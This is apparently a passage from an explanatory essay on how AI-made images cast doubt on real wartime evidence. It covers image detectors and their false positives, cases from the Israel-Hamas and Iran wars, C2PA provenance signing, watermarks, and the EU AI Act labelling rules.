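Courts already have ways to deal with forged documents and altered photographs. Dashti (2026), in *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof*, explains that a video becomes persuasive when its source, location, weather and satellite images are consistent and witnesses support it. He proposes that anyone at the International Criminal Court who objects that a video may be AI-made should have to give a specific reason before the judges order closer checks. The accused would not have to prove that the video was fake, but would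 have to say more than "this could be fake", a requirement that Ismail's accusers on Bluesky did not face.

Raising a doubt is easier than carrying out such checks, which are slow and expensive. They are hardest to carry out in war. Dashti notes that messaging apps can remove data about when and where someone filmed a video, and that platforms may delete footage of atrocities before investigators save it. Careful records can prove that nobody changed a file after investigators received it, but not that it was genuine when it arrived.

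Witnesses may also be in danger. During Iran's crackdown on protesters in January 2026, guards at checkpoints searched phones and detained people who had protest footage. Alimardani and Rigot describe photographs from Shiraz that showed only blood on the pavement, because raising the phone any higher risked attracting attention. Such photographs give investigators very little to check. Even successful verification may come after people have decided what to believe.

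People also have to trust an institution before its word can settle anything. Tech Policy Press' *In Post-Authenticity AI Age, Knowledge Institutions Matter More Than Ever* warns that the institutions people rely on to judge truth are losing their standing. Iran is an extreme case. When Israel and the United States bombed the country in June 2025, some Iranians did not believe the strikes were killing civilians, because their government had lied to them for decades. After US strikes hit a school in Minab in February 2026, Iran's foreign minister posted a photograph of rows of freshly dug graves. Some opposition accounts abroad called it AI-generated, but later checks confirmed it was real.

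The opposition had good reason to distrust the minister, and AI made it easy to dismiss a real picture as fake. The distrust was much older than the technology, so better detection would not have removed its cause, although more convincing fakes might have made it worse.

The Russian state controls the courts as well as television, so the institutions that should expose official lies can help spread them. In April 2022 the defence ministry dismissed images of dead civilians in the Ukrainian town of Bucha as staged. A law passed the month before set prison terms of up to 15 years for spreading "false information" about the armed forces.

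Wilde's approach therefore needs institutions independent of the government whose conduct is in question. Some can work from abroad or without official approval. For example, the Human Rights Activists News Agency compiled a 1,350-page record of the January crackdown in Iran that includes names. But a government can block such work or call it foreign propaganda, and people who have learned to distrust every side may ignore it. That would be much like the outcome Doronichev feared. It would also help a government with something to hide, because people who think everyone is lying have little reason to act on evidence of a massacre.

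## Detectors and provenance records as remedies

Doronichev hoped that software could do much of the checking that Wilde leaves to institutions. In his Decential interview, he proposed building detectors into marketplaces, dating apps and social media platforms, where people come across unfamiliar images. He also proposed a blockchain ledger holding a cryptographic signature of every photograph taken. According to the interviewer's paraphrase, he complained that the industry concentrated on making content easier to create and put little engineering into trust, safety, authenticity and moderation.

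Doronichev described the ideal result as a magnifying glass that a user could hold over any picture. It might show that the picture first appeared as a news photograph, that someone then altered it in Photoshop, and that an AI image generator later changed the background. That history has to come from records, since a detector cannot supply it.

### How a detector works

Developers train a detector on two large collections of images, one real and one AI-made. The software adjusts its internal settings until it can tell the two apart, without anyone listing the features that matter. It then scores each new image, for example as 80% likely to be AI-made, and the operator decides how high the score must be for an image to count as fake.

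The features that reveal a fake image are often too fine to see. Kvitnitsky says in *5 Q’s with Anatoly Kvitnitsky, CEO of AI or Not* that his company compares an image's pixel patterns with those of photographs from devices such as iPhones and Canon cameras.

JPEG compression saves space by discarding fine detail that people barely notice, including some of the traces that detectors rely on, as *DailyBench* (2026) found in tests on recent image generators. According to *Déjà VAE* (2026), resizing an image and saving it again as a JPEG, or blurring it slightly, lowered the performance of trained detectors by 19 to 27 points. Social media platforms routinely resize and compress uploads, so a fake can lose its traces even if nobody is trying to hide them.

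Optic's own tool had this weakness. In *Testing AI or Not* (2023), the investigative group Bellingcat reports that the tool correctly identified all 100 images it was given from the generator Midjourney. When Bellingcat shrank ten of the files, the tool labelled seven as real, including every photorealistic one. It also labelled 6 of 20 real photographs from competitions as AI-made, perhaps because they were unusually sharp and bright.

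New generators cause a different problem, because their images may carry traces that were not in the training collection. In CJR's *Do AI Detection Tools Work?* (2025), the computer scientist Siwei Lyu explains that detectors go out of date unless developers train them on new kinds of data. Kvitnitsky said AI or Not updates its models several times a week. Detectors are also getting better at handling compressed images. In the *DailyBench* tests, the FPD method was still 82% accurate on heavily compressed images from the generator FLUX.2, but only 74% on those from Stable Diffusion 3.5.

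### Why half the flags can be wrong

Even an accurate detector can raise many false alarms when most images are real. The Decoder's *Optics AI or Not is free and can detect AI-generated images* reports that Optic claims 95% accuracy for its detector. Suppose this figure holds equally for real and fake images, and a platform checks 10,000 images, of which 500 are fake. The detector flags 475 of the fakes and misses 25. It also wrongly flags 5% of the 9,500 real images, another 475, so half of its 950 flags are wrong.

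The share of flags that are right depends on how common fakes are. If half the images were fake, 95% of the flags would be right. If only 1% were fake, the detector would flag 95 fakes and 495 real images, so only 16% of the flags would be right. In the original example, a verdict of "real" is much more reliable than a flag, since only 25 of the 9,050 unflagged images are fake.

The same detector may therefore suit one of Doronichev's uses and not another. A bank that gets a flag on a driving licence can ask the customer for more proof, and a dating app can ask for a live selfie. But in this example, a social media platform that automatically labelled every flagged image would discredit one real picture for every fake it exposed. Requiring a higher score before flagging an image would reduce false alarms but let more fakes through.

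### A real photograph from the Hamas attack

A false positive became a public controversy in October 2023. Five days after Hamas attacked Israel, the office of Israeli Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu posted photographs of dead infants. Jackson Hinkle, a critic of Israel with more than half a million followers, then posted a screenshot in which AI or Not labelled one of the photographs as AI-made. A 404 Media reporter ran the picture through the tool and got the same result (*AI Images Detectors Are Being Used to Discredit the Real Horrors*).

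Hany Farid, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, who specialises in manipulated images, found no sign of AI in the photograph. He told 404 Media that a table leg and a screw had the straight, regular shapes that generators of the time usually got wrong, and that the shadows were consistent with a light from above. His detector and four other tools the reporter tried classified the photograph as real. Farid stressed that no detector could settle the question alone. He also said he did not know what the photograph showed, and that a coroner would have to judge.

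Researchers at the ADL, an American organisation that fights antisemitism, report in *Generative Artificial Intelligence (GAI)* that the tool AI or Not gave them different answers for two copies of the same image. It labelled the copy from Netanyahu's account as AI-made and a copy from Google's image search as human-made.

Optic did not immediately respond to 404 Media. *Generative AI and misinformation on the Israel-Hamas digital frontline* (Hnatiuk, 2023) quotes a post by AI or Not that called the result "inconclusive" because someone had compressed the photograph and blurred a name tag. This would explain why two copies got different verdicts. But users had seen the photograph labelled as AI-made, and the tool had correctly recognised six of seven compressed real photographs in Bellingcat's small test. AI or Not changed chief executives that month, so the post may not reflect Doronichev's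 view.

The error spread much further than the correction. The ADL counted more than 22 million impressions for Hinkle's post and 156,000 for a post showing that AI or Not had also called the picture human-made. An AI-written entry in the OECD's incident database, *AI-Generated Image Shared as War Propaganda in Israel-Hamas Conflict* (2023), repeats the claim that detection tools had confirmed the image was fake. Farid called such results "a second level of disinformation". A screenshot from a detector makes the claim that a picture is fake harder to doubt because it looks like independent proof.

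### Detection during the 2026 Iran war

Three years later, detectors were still making this kind of mistake. *Leading AI Image Detection Tools Mislead Online Users* (Blachez, Rubinson and Chomnalez, 2026) describes a test by NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources. NewsGuard took 15 real images of the Iran war from credible sources and used AI to make two altered versions of each. The light edit improved the lighting and blurred the background, while the heavy edit changed the meaning, for example by adding a missile strike. NewsGuard then ran all 45 images through five detectors.

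| Detector | Real images flagged | Light edits flagged | Heavy edits flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI or Not | 7% | 87% | 100% |
| Hive | 0% | 27% | 73% |
| ScamAI | 40% | 93% | 80% |
| Sightengine | 0% | 27% | 33% |
| ZeroGPT | 20% | 80% | 93% |

For Hive's heavy edits, the article also gives a count of nine images, which would be 60%.

The two detectors that never flagged a real image also missed more heavy edits than the others. AI or Not caught every heavy edit but wrongly flagged one of the 15 real images. Kvitnitsky told Blachez and colleagues that low image quality can sometimes cause a false positive. Fifteen images are too few to estimate the tool's false positive rate, which could be below 1% or around 30%.

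AI or Not's promotional page, *AI Image Detector*, quotes NewsGuard's phrase "a perfect 100 percent" and explains that it refers to heavily altered images, but does not mention the false positive. The company also promises that the tool will still catch a fake after a screenshot or a re-save, which seems inconsistent with Kvitnitsky's remark about image quality.

The results for light edits reveal a disagreement about what a detector should flag. Flagging those images is defensible because AI did alter them, but a viewer who reads "AI-generated" will probably conclude that the event never happened, even when the software only brightened a real photograph. At least one detector disagreed with the others on 35 of the 45 images, so checking with several tools would often fail to settle the question.

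This ambiguity affected a dispute during the war. Netanyahu posted a video of himself in a café to disprove rumours that an Iranian missile had killed or maimed him. Hive rated the video 96.9% likely to be AI-generated, and some users cited the score as proof that he was dead. Blachez and colleagues think a filter or light edit that blurred the background probably caused the result. Other images from the café confirmed that the video was real.

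In March 2026 a user on X tried to discredit photographs of a strike on Niloofar Square in Tehran with coloured "heatmaps" that supposedly revealed signs of AI. According to *How AI Content Detection is Being Weaponized in the Iran War* (anlen and Alimardani, 2026), the heatmaps themselves appear to be fabricated rather than produced by a detector. The photographer, Erfan Kouchari, posted his originals beside the edited versions but doubted that they would convince his accusers. A second photographer had recorded the same scene seconds later from another position, which was much better evidence of authenticity than any detector score.

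In another case, a user on X ran real forensic software on a New York Times photograph of crowds in Tehran. The user analysed a screenshot of an Instagram post instead of the original file, so compression and the surrounding interface made the results meaningless. The thread still drew more than 600,000 views. More accurate detectors would not have prevented either deception, because the accusers controlled what their followers saw.

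### Signing a photograph at capture

Doronichev's ledger would avoid guessing from pixels by recording real photographs when people take them. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, or C2PA, publishes an open standard for a similar kind of provenance record, called Content Credentials. With a camera that supports signing, the process works roughly as follows:

1. The camera stores a private key, a secret number used for signing. A certificate links the matching public key, which anyone can see, to the device or its maker.
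2. When someone takes a photograph, the camera calculates a hash, a short code derived from the image data. Changing a single pixel would produce a different hash.
3. The camera puts the hash into a record, along with details such as the time and device, and signs the record with its private key.
4. A viewer's software recalculates the hash and compares it with the one in the record. It uses the public key to check the signature, then looks for the signer on a list of trusted ones.
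5. If someone edits the photograph in a program that supports the standard, the program adds a new signed record of the changes.

If the checks succeed, the viewer knows which device or program signed the file and that nobody has changed it since. The signature does not prove that the scene was not staged or that the caption is true. A camera can also validly sign a photograph of a fake image shown on a screen.

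A signed date could still help against one of the most common wartime deceptions. Most of the misleading images that fact-checkers found early in the Israel-Hamas war were real footage from other places or earlier conflicts, according to Poynter (2023). A perfect AI detector would correctly pass this footage as real, but a signed record showing that it came from an earlier year would expose the false caption.

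Provenance records depend on the camera protecting its key and signing only what it captures. Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed* reports that Nikon had to cancel every certificate it had issued after a user showed that its cameras could sign images fraudulently.

Doronichev gave the iPhone as his example in 2023, and Apple announced a feature close to his idea in September 2026 (Apple, 2026). The main camera's sensor in the iPhone 18 Pro signs the data it captures, and Apple's servers turn the data into a reference image that works like a negative. Viewers can compare it with the ordinary photograph to see what has changed. But the feature is optional and works only in a special mode on the Pro models (MacRumors, *iPhone 18 Pro Introduces 'Apple Reference Image' to Verify Photo Authenticity*, 2026). Doronichev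 wanted a record of every photograph from every camera.

### Ledgers, credentials and watermarks

A C2PA record is usually stored inside the file, and the standard does not require a blockchain. Doronichev's ledger would store the record separately, so removing data from the file would not destroy the record. However, an exact hash matches only an identical file, so once a platform shrinks a photograph, searching the ledger for the new file's hash would not find the original record.

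To recover the match, the ledger would need a fingerprint that stays similar when the picture changes slightly, like the vectors Optic used to find copied art. C2PA also allows a fingerprint or an invisible watermark to link a picture back to a copy of its record stored online.

As Doronichev said of NFTs, a blockchain protects a record but does not verify its contents. If a flaw like Nikon's let someone register fakes as photographs, the false entries would stay on the ledger permanently, and somebody would have to keep a separate list of entries to ignore.

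Many real photographs will have no record, because the camera does not support signing or an app has removed the data. C2PA answers "Maybe" when asked whether people should distrust media without credentials, though it says it does not want such media to become second-class. Viewers may treat it as second-class anyway. Saeed Ismail, the man in Gaza whose accusers thought he was an AI creation, would then also have had to produce credentials, whether or not his phone supported signing.

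Records can also endanger the people who make them. C2PA does not require a photographer's name, but if a phone signs everything with the same key, anyone can tell that two photographs came from the same device. Nobody could delete that link from Doronichev's permanent ledger. If Iranian guards seized a protester's phone at a checkpoint, they might be able to connect it to footage published months earlier.

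Microsoft is exploring ways to verify a file while hiding who signed it, and has released a prototype. C2PA describes another approach. A witness sends signed footage to a human rights organisation, which checks it and removes the identifying details before passing it on. Viewers have to trust the organisation, so this approach still needs the independent institutions that Wilde calls for.

Invisible watermarks mark AI-made files instead of real ones. The generator makes tiny changes that people cannot see but matching software can find. Google puts its SynthID watermark in content that its AI makes or alters, according to the European Broadcasting Union's review of these tools, EBU (2026). OpenAI has also adopted SynthID, while Meta uses its own watermark. Because the software looks for a signal that the company added deliberately, it should raise fewer false alarms than a detector that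 relies on accidental traces.

But a missing watermark proves very little. Reuters found that Meta's checker missed some of the company's own AI images after they were cropped, and the EBU saw SynthID's checker miss a photograph of a screen showing a Google AI image. A propagandist can also choose a generator that adds no watermark. Google also watermarks real pictures that its AI has altered, so someone could use Google's AI to make a trivial edit to a real photograph and cite the watermark as evidence that it is fake.

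Microsoft researchers evaluated signed records, watermarks and fingerprints and concluded that no single technology can reliably distinguish AI-made media from authentic media, according to Campus Technology's *No Foolproof Method Exists for Detecting AI-Generated Media* (2026). Combining the methods helps to some extent. For example, a watermark can be used to find a lost record. If a file has neither, investigators have to rely on a detector's estimate and the slower work of finding witnesses and other footage.

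### What the rules require in December 2026

The European Union's AI Act requires AI companies to add marks that software can read to the images, audio, video and text their systems generate. This requirement began on 2 August 2026 for new systems and on 2 December for those already on the market, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* (2026). The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

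Since August, the Act has also required deployers (those who use an AI system) to label deepfakes visibly. They must label AI-written text on matters of public interest too, unless a person has reviewed it or taken editorial control. These duties do not fall on platforms specifically, and Net Influencer notes that it is unclear how they apply to an individual creator who uses someone else's AI tool. According to the European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026), a voluntary code of practice sets out how companies can comply.

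Meta has pledged to label AI content where appropriate, and TikTok says it usually labels content made with its own AI tools. X withholds payments from users who post unlabelled AI videos of armed conflict. Google, OpenAI, Meta and TikTok now each offer the public ways to check whether a file was made with that company's tools. Doronichev's complaint that the industry neglects authenticity is therefore less fair than it was in 2023, although companies may still spend far more on making content than on verifying it.

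European law requires marks on AI output but does not require cameras to sign real photographs, which is the opposite of the approach behind Doronichev's ledger. The law will work best on companies that regulators can identify and fine. An anonymous propagandist running an open model on a private computer can remove the marking software, ignore the labelling rules and post the image as an ordinary photograph.
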